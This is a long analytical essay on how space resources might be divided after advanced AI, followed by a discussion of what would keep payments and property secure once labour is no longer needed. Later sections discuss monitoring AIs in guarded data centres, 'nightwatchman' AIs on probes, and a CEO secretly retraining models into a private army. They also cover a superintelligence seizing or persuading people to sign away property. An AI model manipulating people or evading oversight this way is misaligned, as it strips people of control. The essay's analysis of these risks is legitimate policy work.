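Poor countries have little to offer in exchange for a share of what rich countries already own. They have a better claim to resources that nobody owns yet, and nearly all of those are in space. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, the Sun makes up 99.8% of the solar system's mass and gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. *Space governance*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says early work on rules for space could matter because almost all of humanity's future could take place beyond Earth, but that the path to making a difference is less clear than for some other problems.

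Landymore (2026) reports in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, founder of the AI investment firm Situational Awareness, said he was saving money for entire galaxies. Such plans assume that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence, an assumption that the essay *On owning galaxies* attributes to a lack of imagination. If property rights do survive, the rules for acquiring property in space could matter more than any tax levied on Earth.

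### What the law allows now

More than 110 countries, including every major space power, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It forbids any country to appropriate outer space or a celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by other means. Governments must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so most lawyers conclude that a company can't own part of the Moon either. Under the treaty, the use of space must benefit all countries, but no one has to make any payments. Any country can leave with a year's notice.

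The Outer Space Treaty does not mention mining. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell whatever they extract from asteroids and other bodies in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing, since nobody owns the high seas but a trawler's owner keeps the catch. The comparison is much weaker if machines can take everything. A company whose robots took apart an entire asteroid would own all the material without ever having claimed the asteroid. A company that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could use all the sunlight without owning any land.

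The Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement on conduct in space, also treat mining as compatible with the ban on appropriation. Since 2020, 76 countries have signed them, according to Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Takes #2*, and 13 have joined the rival Chinese-led International Lunar Research Station. Only five countries have landed on the Moon, so most signatories have accepted a right they can't yet use.

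On 3 November 2026, Trump proclaimed that the solar system and everything beyond it are "the province of all humans" and open to settlement by American citizens. Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council's staff in Trump's first term, told Smith (2026, *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”*) that this is fully consistent with the Outer Space Treaty, but that "the province of all humans" does not make space a global commons in a legal sense. On that reading, anyone may settle space without owing anything to the people who stay behind. The proclamation included no funding or instructions.

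A United Nations working group is drafting principles for the use of space resources and published a consolidated version in September 2026. In *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, Ünüvar (2026) suggests the principles may become the foundations of international law on the subject. They would not be binding, and governments still have to negotiate them before a meeting in April 2027.

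The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its members to setting up an international regime that shares the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries. It also covers the rest of the solar system, but nothing beyond it. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

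The deep seabed shows what such a regime might look like. Under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals beyond national waters are also common heritage, and the International Seabed Authority manages them. A company that wants a site has to propose an area large enough for two mines and split it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority picks one half and reserves it for developing countries or for its own mining body. Since the company doesn't know which half it will get, it gains nothing by making one of them worse.

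The same rule could work for asteroids, but powerful countries have resisted the seabed regime. In 1994 its members weakened it, largely to satisfy industrial countries, dropping a requirement that companies transfer technology. The United States still did not join. In April 2025, while the International Seabed Authority was negotiating its rules for commercial mining, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law.

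### Whoever gets there first

Without an agreement, something close to first possession will apply, so whoever reaches and uses a resource will keep it. An opinion piece in California Globe favours this approach and calls for "space squatters" modelled on the settlers of the American West, who established property through use and investment before the state recognised it. The writer adds that other celestial bodies have no existing owner.

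However, the American precedent limited how much land one person could claim, because the Homestead Act of 1862 required settlers to live on their 160 acres and improve them for five years. Self-replicating robots would remove that limit in space, since they could occupy and improve thousands of asteroids for the same owner.

Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* applies two older theories of ownership to the Moon. John Locke held that people come to own unowned land by working on it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. The nineteenth-century economist Henry George held that people should keep what they build, but the community should collect the value of the land itself. Locke's condition might let the first people to claim a few craters on the Moon own them, but it would rule out claiming the Sun this way, because there is no other star within four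 light-years.

The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, worries that a single country or company could make a temporary technological lead permanent by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. He suggests that this could increase the energy available to it about a billionfold. If two companies have robot industries in space that double every year, and one started three years earlier, that company stays eight times as large as its rival while both keep growing. It owns 89% of the resources when nothing is left to claim. A billionfold increase takes thirty doublings, so the rival would have thirty years to catch up. After that, it could gain more resources only by buying them or fighting for them.

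A first mover might not need a large initial lead. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a scenario in which a country that already has mines and factories in space invests far more in them than its rivals would consider sensible, while those rivals are busy competing for survival on Earth. The country might still lose to an opponent on Earth with much better AI.

First possession could also waste much of what there is to divide. If two equally capable owners race for a galaxy worth 100 to each, each might spend up to 50 to get there sooner. If both spend that much, they use up the galaxy's whole value. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a race in which owners burn the energy of whole stars to launch more and faster probes. Such a race would favour people who want only to acquire more. According to the essay, nobody knows whether most of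 a star's energy can physically be harvested quickly enough for this, so the waste may be small.

### Selling to the highest bidder

An auction would avoid a race to claim resources. The United States has auctioned licences for radio frequencies since 1994 and raised more than $200 billion. Bidders might otherwise have spent that money lobbying for the same licences. But a country would have to appropriate a galaxy before selling it, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids, so either an international body would have to be the seller or governments would have to change the treaty.

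The result would depend heavily on how wealth was distributed when the sale took place. If a few people owned nearly everything by then, they would buy nearly all the resources on sale. Dividing the revenue equally among all living people would help a great deal. Each person could then spend their share on a galaxy or keep the money.

Auctioning galaxies and sharing the proceeds equally is almost the same as giving everyone an equal claim that they can sell, if the price is the same. The main difference is that people who do nothing end up with cash after an auction and with galaxies after an equal division. This matters if many people don't understand what they are giving up.

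### Equal claims

Left-libertarians such as Steiner would start from equal claims, because nobody made the stars. The division then depends on whether those claims belong to people or to countries. In a discussion at the Foresight Institute, James Bennett calls the international division of radio bands a terrible way to divide a commons, because a rule of one slot per entity gives small nations large amounts of bandwidth. Tonga benefited from a similar system around 1990, when it acquired several satellite positions and leased them to others.

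Dividing space equally among countries would make individual shares very unequal. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations received an equal part of 20 billion galaxies, Tuvalu's 10,000 or so inhabitants would have about 10,000 galaxies each, while about fourteen people would share each of India's. Dividing by population would correct this, but if governments held the claims, China's would control about 17% of the total. Some critics of Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, fear this outcome because an autocracy could then rule its part of the universe forever. Giving each person a claim in their own name would reduce this danger, provided people could use their claims against their government's wishes.

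A different drawback of giving everyone identical portions is that people want different things. To address this, Ronald Dworkin in 1981 imagined an auction among shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island, who each receive the same number of clamshells and bid with them for everything there. The division is fair if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle, a condition Dworkin called the envy test. Economists call the outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes.

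Suppose there are 100 near galaxies and 100 far ones. Ana, who wants to stay in touch with Earth, values a near galaxy at 3 and a far one at 1. Ben, who would rather be left alone, values a near galaxy at 1 and a far one at 2. Each has 100 tokens. If the auctioneer starts at half a token per galaxy, Ana asks for 200 near galaxies and Ben for 200 far ones, twice as many as there are, so both prices rise. At one token each, Ana can afford all the near galaxies and Ben all the far ones, and nobody wants more than is for sale.

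| Division | Ana gets | Worth to Ana | Ben gets | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 near, 50 far | 200 | 50 near, 50 far | 150 |
| Equal-budget auction | 100 near | 300 | 100 far | 200 |

Both do better than under the equal split. Neither envies the other, since Ben's galaxies would be worth only 100 to Ana and hers only 100 to him. There would be no envy with different valuations either, because Ana and Ben have the same budget, so each could have bought the other's bundle but chose not to.

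If Ben had Ana's tastes, the price of a near galaxy would rise to 1.5 tokens and that of a far one would fall to 0.5. Ana and Ben could each buy 50 of each kind, so the auction would do as well as the equal split. Real auctions of this type are harder to run, because people want particular combinations and most goods can't be divided. Still, the Wharton business school has used a version since 2013 to assign places on its courses.

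The auction equalises what people can buy, but doesn't try to equalise how satisfied they are. Ana and Ben each use their own scale, so her 300 and his 200 don't show that Ana is happier. Someone with no interest in galaxies would get nothing useful for their 100 tokens, and would want to exchange them for something on Earth.

### When claims trade for existing wealth

Plan A allows this exchange. In its epilogue, people receive claims on resources in space and may trade them for assets on Earth. Some buy up other people's galaxies, and the pre-AGI distribution of wealth ends up shaping who owns the universe. Plan A accepts that this creates a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by 2026 standards. The AI Futures Project lists its space governance plan under "Speculative Analysis", away from the main scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors feared policymakers in Washington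 would find a discussion of galaxy auctions too weird.

The AI researcher Thomas Kwa has estimated what a galaxy might cost. All the world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion, and the reachable universe contains about 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way. If the galaxies together were worth as much as everything else, each would cost $25,000. Kwa treats this as an upper limit. The lower limit is $250, because selling the galaxies for less than about 1% of world assets would look so unfair that a later government might reverse the sale. Both are amounts to invest today, assuming the investment keeps pace with the world's total wealth until the sale.

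The table adds what each price implies if 8.2 billion people begin with equal claims to about 2.4 galaxies each.

| Price of a galaxy | What $1 billion buys | Value of one person's claim | Cost of every galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 4 million galaxies | $610 | $5 trillion |
| $2,500 | 400,000 galaxies | $6,100 | $50 trillion |
| $25,000 | 40,000 galaxies | $61,000 | $500 trillion |

Even at the highest price, a billionaire could own more than 16,000 times as much as someone who kept an equal share. American billionaires had $6.3 trillion in 2024, which would have been more than enough to buy the whole reachable universe at the lowest price, although their own bidding would have driven up the price long before they bought it all.

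Ownership could therefore remain fairly broad or become extremely concentrated, depending on what price ordinary people would accept. Buyers who spent a tenth of the world's assets would get 10% of the galaxies at $25,000 each, or all of them at $2,500 each. Some readers of Plan A doubt that the rich could ever afford more than a small part, because most people would care at least a little about their piece of the universe. But a galaxy that takes millions of years to reach is abstract, and many people might sell theirs to buy a better house.

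Kwa's estimate also depends on how much of the universe probes can reach. Bostrom and colleagues' upper figure of 10<sup>20</sup> stars equals only about a billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way. By the same reasoning, each galaxy would cost $500,000, and there would be one for every eight people.

Citizens who sell their shares in Plan A's epilogue would at least not be desperate, because they receive a dividend of more than $1 million a year. Russians, by comparison, sold their privatisation vouchers after inflation had destroyed their savings. A sale by someone with that dividend is easier to defend as a free choice, but it still binds the seller's descendants, who will never have another chance at an equal share.

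### Claims that nobody can sell

A critic who replied to the epilogue in July 2026 called Plan A far better than the future they expected, but objected that it makes inequality permanent by choice. The critic argues that the rich end up in control only because people can trade their claims, and would therefore ban all transfers, including thousand-year leases and loans against a claim. The critic points out that the law already bans selling organs.

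A complete ban on trade would leave Ana and Ben with the equal split, worth 200 and 150, even though both would gain by swapping. A better rule would let people exchange galaxies only for other galaxies. Dworkin's auction does this if the tokens are worthless outside it, and it would give Ana and Ben their 300 and 200 without letting existing wealth affect the outcome. Officials would still have to watch for disguised sales, such as a swap of ten good galaxies for one bad one and a side payment, but published prices would make lopsided swaps easy to spot.

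The critic expects nearly everyone to find some use for an unsaleable share, for example by mining it and sending the output home. This is plausible for nearby stars, but it won't work for most of the reachable universe, because space is expanding so fast that a probe arriving at a very distant galaxy could never send anything back. Owning such a galaxy means deciding what happens there, or going there. A person who wanted to do neither would have no use for the claim, and a ban on selling would stop them from passing it to someone who would use it.

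The space plan also tentatively suggests a waiting period before people may sell, which it calls somewhat paternalistic. As with company shares, a waiting period would only delay the concentration of ownership.

### Releasing resources in stages

Governments could also leave most of space unallocated. The space plan mentions releasing 10% of resources now, another 10% in a century, another 10% in a millennium, and so on. If the rich of the 2040s acquired 90% of the first tenth, they would have 9% of the total, and people born later could compete for the rest. Governments could use later rounds to correct earlier mistakes.

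Delay would forfeit very little. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so waiting a century would lose about one part in 50 million. But the schedule can't continue indefinitely. If each round came ten times as late as the one before, the tenth would take place in ten billion years. By then, most of the galaxies now within reach would be lost unless somebody had already set out for them.

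The July critic prefers to allocate resources by distance, starting with everything within 1,000 light-years and then adding one shell of 1,000 light-years at a time. If stars were evenly spread, the second shell would hold seven times as much as the first round and the third nineteen times as much, so early owners would have only a small part of the total. The difference would be smaller within the Milky Way because it is flat. The Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, would be allocated in about the 2,500th round. With one round every thousand years, the allocation would advance at the speed of light, so nobody would have to wait long for permission to go further.

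A serious weakness of staged release is that early winners carry an advantage into later rounds. People who own the nearest stars will have the most energy and computing power, and the best starting points for further travel. If later rounds are auctions for money, they will win those too. The critic accepts that the process would need to adjust somewhat for what people already hold, and thinks this problem can be solved. The simplest adjustment would be to give everyone an equal budget in every round, but the early winners would have to agree to it.

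### A share for altruists

The epilogue also reserves 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. This would give part of the universe to people likely to use it for others, and might encourage good behaviour during a dangerous period.

It would also create a very large prize for seeming good. If a million people qualified for a tenth of the 20 billion galaxies, each would receive 2,000, while dividing the rest equally would give everyone about 2.2. At $25,000 per galaxy, an altruist's prize would be worth $50 million. People would soon learn what the judges looked for and act accordingly. The July critic expects most people to respond to the threat of permanent inequality more simply, by accumulating as much as they can beforehand. Judging only what people had done before the prize was announced would prevent most of the pretence, but then the prize could not encourage people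 to behave better.

The space plan also warns that if people expect bargaining power to determine who gets what, they may spend the period of fastest AI progress competing for position instead of cooperating on safety.

### Whether relative shares matter when everyone is rich

The July critic argues that the difference between owning one galaxy and owning a thousand matters because resources ultimately determine how long someone can live. Running a mind takes energy, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. For luxury alone, the difference is probably unimportant, since a single galaxy is already so large. The critic also notes that people in rich countries still die of poverty today, from untreated illness or homelessness, although they are much better off than the poor of past centuries.

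The amount of energy in a galaxy weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. The average American now uses energy at a total rate of roughly 10 kilowatts. If a person could store the hydrogen from a galaxy of 100 billion Suns and use it at that rate, it would last about 4 × 10<sup>44</sup> years, more than 10<sup>34</sup> times the present age of the universe. A life a thousand times longer might be better, but it is hard to call someone with the shorter one deprived, so the comparison with people who die of untreated illness doesn't hold at this scale.

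Relative shares matter more for people who want to create other lives. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with flourishing families, or with a particular religion, can do a thousand times as much with a thousand galaxies as with one. If a few people owned most of the galaxies, they could decide what most of the future contains.

It would make sense to be strictest about equal shares in the solar system, where they bring power over other people, and to allow more trade in distant galaxies. Whoever owned most of the Sun's output could threaten everyone on Earth, but a galaxy's owner might not threaten neighbours millions of light-years away if stars are easy to defend, a possibility that Forethought considers.

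### People who multiply

Digital minds that can copy themselves would undermine equal claims, just as they would undermine equal payments. Suppose a second round takes place a century after the first, and a digital person and all its copies double in number every year. After 33 years there would be about 8.6 billion of them, more than the present human population. If everyone else's numbers stayed the same, they would be entitled to over half of the resources in the second round, and they could keep doubling for the 67 years before it took place.

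Treating all copies of a person as one claimant, as in Bostrom and colleagues' suggestion of a single vote for each clan, removes the incentive to make copies. But it requires a test of who counts as a copy, and a clan could get around it by altering each new member slightly or by raising unrelated minds that reliably shared its aims. The July critic suggests that shaping other minds like this might violate the universal rights that the epilogue promises, but parents have always tried to pass on their values, and it would be difficult to say when such influence becomes a violation.

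A fixed date is easier to administer. Everyone alive on that date would receive a claim, and anyone created later would depend on whoever made them. Nobody could gain by multiplying, but different claimants' heirs would become very unequal. If one family grew by 1% a year for a thousand years and another stayed the same size, each member of the first would end up with about 1/21,000 as much as each member of the second. That would still be more than 11 million stars each, so the rule could meet the sufficiency standard for a long time, but over a thousand years it would fail even a loose standard of equality.

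These rules conflict with releasing resources in stages, because later rounds are partly meant for people not yet born. A reasonable compromise would be to count ordinary children in later rounds but make copies share one claim.

### The case against dividing everything among humans

Common ownership avoids the need to divide resources, but it can leave them unused. A company that must share whatever it finds has less reason to look, and an authority that needs the agreement of 190 governments may never reach a decision. Critics can cite the seabed as an example, though high costs and doubts about the environmental damage have also held back mining there. A single body that managed all of space would also tempt groups to try to take control of it.

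This objection is weaker against equal private claims. Settlers still need a reward, but it doesn't have to be the whole galaxy. If sending a probe costs a billionth of what the galaxy is worth, the claimholder can pay a thousand times the cost and still keep almost everything. Henry George's principle would work similarly in the solar system. An authority could leave a mining company the normal return on its robots and collect the rest as rent. But no one could collect rent from a galaxy if nothing can be sent back from it.

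Equal claims would also give large parts of the universe to people whose plans others find abhorrent. The epilogue proposes universal rights that ban slavery and torture everywhere. Some readers think this is far too little, since a community could avoid both and still raise its children in ignorance of any other way of life. Others reply that the alternative to tolerance is a war over whose values should fill the universe, and that religious tolerance worked better than religious war on Earth.

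AI systems would probably be the ones to settle space, which raises another difficulty. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. They reason that an AI without these rights may have little to lose by attacking humans, while one that can trade with humans has a reason to keep the peace. Their argument concerns AI in general, but it counts against any rule that reserves all of space for humans, whether divided equally or held in common.

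Whether an AI could own a star it helped settle depends on the rule for dividing them. Under common ownership or unsaleable claims, it never could, however much work it had done. Saleable claims would let people offer stars in exchange for that work. A person with two galaxies could offer a tenth of their stars to the AI that settled both, and would still have about 180 billion.

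## What would keep a settlement in force once labour is not needed

A claim to a galaxy, like a dividend or a share certificate, has value only while the people who could ignore it choose to honour it. Rich democracies have mostly kept their promises of pensions and benefits for about a century. Some economists and AI researchers suspect that this was largely because governments and employers needed the people they were paying. If so, full automation would remove that reason.

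### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known version of this argument in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a rich elite rules a poorer majority that can threaten revolution only occasionally, for example during a slump or after a lost war. The elite could promise to share its wealth, but everyone knows it will have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because it gives the majority a say over the next decade's taxes as well as this year's. Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Britain widened its franchise in 1832 and 1867, both times of unrest.

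The majority's threat depended on its ability to withhold labour, taxes and military service. Strikers could stop railways and coal mines, governments that relied on taxes from ordinary people had to bargain with them, and large wars required millions of conscripts. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries raised taxes on the rich most steeply when they fought such wars. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Trammell and Ho add that industry made workers easier to organise, because it brought them together in cities and gave employers a reason to want literate workers.

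The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays named after the "resource curse" of oil states, gives three reasons why states came to care more about ordinary people. Enlightenment ideas spread, growing wealth made it affordable to help people, and states with free, educated and prosperous citizens outcompeted their rivals. AI would make help far cheaper, but having such citizens would no longer give states a competitive advantage. The essays also cite the historian Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017), which attributes nearly all large falls in inequality to mass war, revolution, state collapse or plague.

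People could lose their bargaining power without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to run. Companies that replace their workers with AI undercut those that don't. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies then has less reason to listen to voters, and the companies can pay for lobbying and media that make this seem normal. Each step makes the next harder to resist, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

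Fear explains some of the most important concessions, but people in power have made others because they were persuaded or wanted votes. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war or any risk of revolution, and many countries have since extended rights to groups too small to threaten anybody.

### Evidence from oil states

Governments funded by oil come closest to having an income that requires few workers. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil-producing states in the developing world were 50% more likely than others to have autocratic rulers. He argues that this is because oil income lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a strong police force without asking the public for money.

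Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries from foreign companies. If Ross and Andersen are right, oil harms democracy mainly when rulers receive the profits themselves.

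The exceptions mostly had working institutions before the money arrived. Botswana, like Norway, was already a democracy. It held free elections before independence in 1966, and prospectors found its first great diamond deposit in 1967. Its ruling party finally lost an election in 2024 and handed over power peacefully. In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, Teodoro Obiang had already ruled for well over a decade when oil production took off in the 1990s. He is still president, and most of the population stayed poor through the boom. In 2006, Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik similarly found that resources slowed economic growth in countries with weak institutions but not in those with strong ones.

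This is encouraging for countries that are already democracies. But Norwegians still do most of their country's work and pay most of its taxes, so Norway's experience does not show what happens when labour loses its value.

The Gulf monarchies are a closer test of the argument. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about a tenth of residents are citizens, and foreigners do most of the work. Citizens receive free healthcare, subsidised housing and well-paid government jobs, while the foreign workers get little of this and can't vote. The rulers are therefore most generous to people whose labour they hardly need, which counts against the simplest form of the argument. But the rulers want those citizens' loyalty, and they can change the terms. In 2024 Kuwait's emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, so Kuwaitis kept their benefits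 but lost most of their say over them.

### People who already live without working

Trammell and Ho think the argument about bargaining power may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country pays large sums to people whose labour is worth little on the market, including the disabled, the destitute and above all the old. Public pensions alone cost rich countries about 8% of GDP on average. If payments to people who don't work can last for generations, they could also continue when hardly anyone works.

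But pensions are a special case. Most voters expect to receive one and have parents who already do, so each generation of workers has a selfish reason to keep the system going. Robot owners would have little reason to expect ever to live on the public payment. Disability benefits are better evidence, since most taxpayers never claim them, but they are much smaller and governments cut them more readily.

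Pensioners also vote, and the soldiers and police officers who enforce election results have parents too. Their example shows that people can manage without being economically useful as long as they keep political power, but not that they could keep that power if neither the economy nor the army depended on any large group of people.

### A promise among owners

Even if only the owners can enforce anything by then, they might still share if each needed the others' cooperation and the others made sharing a condition of it. Trammell and Ho call this a "philanthropic equilibrium". Rich taxpayers already do something similar, since each helps to fund the courts that make the others pay.

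A simple repeated game shows how this could work. In every period, each owner gains b from cooperating with the others and pays t to the public. Anyone who stops paying keeps the gain for that period, and then the others refuse to cooperate with them ever again. The discount factor d is what income in the next period is worth compared with income now. An owner who always pays gets a total worth (b − t) / (1 − d), and one who stops gets b once. Paying is at least as good when:

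t ≤ d × b

If b is 100 and d is 0.9, the owners could sustain any payment up to 90. The table uses a payment of 30.

| What happens | Total value to each owner |
|---|---|
| All owners keep paying | 700 |
| One owner stops and the others cut it off | 100, for the owner who stops |
| All agree to stop paying and keep cooperating | 1,000 |

No owner would stop paying alone, but all of them would gain if they stopped together. An arrangement in which nobody pays and nobody expects anyone to pay is just as stable as the generous one, and the public has no part in choosing between them. Trammell and Ho warn that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could upset the generous arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

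Rapid technological change would weaken even the threat against a single cheat. If an owner thought there was an 80% chance of no longer needing the others by the next period, d could be at most 0.2, and the largest payment the threat could enforce would fall from 90 to 20.

The outcome changes if the public can itself penalise owners for stopping payments. If people could make each owner lose 40 a period whenever payments stopped, owners who stopped together would each be left with 60, compared with 70 if they kept paying, so they would rather pay. Strikes used to impose such losses. Most proposed safeguards are meant either to replace strikes or to prevent owners from stopping the payments.

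### Constitutions

Writing the payment into a constitution makes it harder to repeal. An amendment to the US constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that gives up human dignity or the principle of a democratic and social state.

Germany adopted that rule in 1949 because its previous constitution had failed. In March 1933 parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws alone, by more than the required two-thirds majority. The government had already arrested or excluded the Communist members, and stormtroopers stood inside the building during the vote. Few constitutions last long even without violence. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that the typical constitution since 1789 lasted about 19 years.

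A constitution can still help people act together. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that rulers obey limits when citizens agree on what counts as a violation and expect one another to resist it. A rule such as "30% of capital income, divided equally" would make agreement easier than a right to "a fair share", because everyone would notice if the figure became 25%. But the citizens in Weingast's account can resist because the ruler needs some of them. If nobody needs them, a clear rule would help them recognise a violation but would not give them a way to stop it.

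### Shares and switches

Spreading ownership among citizens would give more people a legal voice inside companies. Trammell and Ho mention that special rules could let small shareholders veto certain changes, which might stop a company from diluting their holdings. These protections all depend on courts and on whoever keeps the ownership records. In 1994 the managers of a Russian aluminium smelter in Krasnoyarsk, who controlled both the plant and its share register, deleted a foreign-backed investor's stake of about 20% from the register.

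Trammell and Ho therefore consider giving each citizen ownership of particular physical machines or buildings, fitted with a device that lets the owner redirect them, shut them down or even destroy them. People could then switch off some capital, as workers now withhold their labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. They include it partly to show how far control over capital could go.

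A switch that lets citizens turn off machines works as a safeguard only if the owners of other machines can't do without the ones that have it. If every machine had a switch at first but new ones didn't, and the capital stock grew by 18% a year, citizens could switch off less than 4% of all machines after twenty years. Any law would have to cover new machines and replacements, and inspectors would have to check that the switches were real.

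If one person can stop a power station, that person can blackmail a city, and so can a hacker who steals the shutdown code. Requiring thousands of owners to agree would make blackmail harder, but it would also make a strike harder. Owners would also lose income while their machines stood idle, and a government with robot police could go from door to door and force them to switch the machines back on. The best version would probably require agreement from a substantial minority of the owners in a region, perhaps a fifth, and would slow production without destroying anything.

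### AI systems that refuse to help with a coup

Coups have often failed because soldiers would not carry them out. In August 1991, elite Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. An automated army could remove this protection. *The Intelligence Curse* notes that far fewer people would have to go along with an order, but also that software could enforce limits on who may give orders. It leaves open whether coups would become easier.

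*AI 2040*'s Plan A relies on such limits. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments hand the "sovereignty layer" to AI systems around 2040, once they are very certain that the systems are aligned. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses any attempt to use them in a coup. Until the handover, the AI systems stay in guarded data centres, where systems from other companies and countries watch everything they do.

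If it worked, this would replace the soldiers' refusal with something more dependable. It would protect elections, which are what protect pensioners now, but it would not prevent a lawful decision to pay people less, such as Alaska's dividend cuts. Governments could add the payment itself to the rules that the AI systems enforce, but the payment, including any mistakes in it, would then be harder to change than anything in a constitution.

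### Guardians aboard space probes

Distance makes enforcement much harder in space. If someone conquered a neighbour's galaxy, it might take millions of years for anyone else to find out. Forethought therefore argues that the enforcer must already be there, so every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI named after Robert Nozick's idea of a minimal state that only keeps order.

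The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony. It would monitor industry and new AI systems, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman. It would prevent people from seizing others' property, creating suffering on a vast scale or endangering the universe. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies and perhaps collect taxes. Colonists would govern themselves in all other matters.

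Such a guardian could protect an equal division of space from any later conqueror, but it would protect one in which ten people owned everything just as reliably. Forethought calls the plan a lock-in event and would settle the final rules only after careful reflection, even if this delayed the first probes.

Forethought also describes a trade-off between using one design and using many. Suppose any design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If all colonies use the same one, there is a 1% chance of losing them all. With 100 independent designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed, but each flawed design would affect only about a hundredth of the colonies. Variety is therefore safer if failures stay local, but much more dangerous if a single rogue colony could destroy everyone else, which Forethought thinks physics might allow.

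### Who appoints and corrects the guardians

Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen should accept updates from "legitimate authorities", for example after a universal vote, but largely leaves open who those authorities would be. A vote that included Andromeda would take about five million years because signals would have to travel there and back, so in practice whoever wrote the first version would govern for a very long time.

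On Earth, AI companies would probably write the first version. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that a chief executive could secretly turn a company's AI into a private army. In a reply to *On owning galaxies*, he argues that the executive would have to replace the alignment team with people who were both highly competent and willing to betray everyone, then retrain every important model without a whistleblower noticing. He adds that OpenAI's chief executive has not even managed to stop earlier alignment teams from leaving and founding competitors. Another commenter asked whether it would be equally hard for a whole company to favour itself over the rest of the world. This is a stronger worry because employees who own shares might all gain.

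Spreading the power to change the rules among several bodies would help. The table assumes five of them, each with an independent 10% chance that someone with bad intentions controls it.

| Approval needed for a change | Chance that captured bodies can impose a harmful change | Chance that captured bodies can block a correction |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
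| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five bodies to agree almost rules out a harmful change, but it makes mistakes very hard to correct. A majority rule protects well against harmful changes and still allows corrections, provided that the bodies are independent. If all five took advice from the same company's AI, they could all make the same mistake.

The guardians' users would also need to know that the AI had no hidden aims. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code. Nobody can give such guarantees for current AI systems, so both this plan and Plan A's handover depend on research that has not yet succeeded.

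### Whether property would survive superintelligence

Simon Lermen thinks, in *On owning galaxies*, that all such planning overlooks what property depends on. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they hold because someone can enforce them. The Aztecs lost their gold because the Spanish had the stronger army. A chief executive whose superintelligence obeyed him personally would not step down just because the board produced a document saying he must. A superintelligence with its own aims would have even less reason to obey the board.

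Lermen adds that an AI could take everything without breaking the law, by persuading people to sign it away. Ordinary property law offers little protection, because it lets adults make bad bargains. This risk is a further argument for holdings that people can't sell.

Alexander replied that property might survive if alignment continues in its present form and succeeds. Companies now train AI systems to follow a written specification, with roughly the instructions an employer would give a good remote worker: serve users, obey the law and defer to certain people. If a superintelligence still followed such a document, the existing economy could continue, partly because the people in charge would be rich and would have little time to design a replacement. Lermen answered that companies write these documents for chatbots, and that training a system to behave well in familiar situations doesn't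 give it a motive to behave well when it could take over. Alexander concedes that today's systems are not fully aligned even in this sense, and he presents his scenario as a possibility rather than a prediction.

*dos capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel's essay, says it is odd to assume that property rights will last indefinitely while calling for heavy taxes on wealth, as the essay does. It also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls that assumption bizarre. But a legal system can tax property heavily and still protect the rest, as Norway's does, which weakens the point about taxes.

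Lermen's objection applies to more than property, because an AI that ignored share registers would presumably ignore tax laws and constitutions too. The objection is therefore a reason to solve alignment first, but not a reason to prefer a basic income to capital grants. Even if AI systems followed the law, lawmakers could still reduce people's property as well as their payments.

### Trade as a reason for peace

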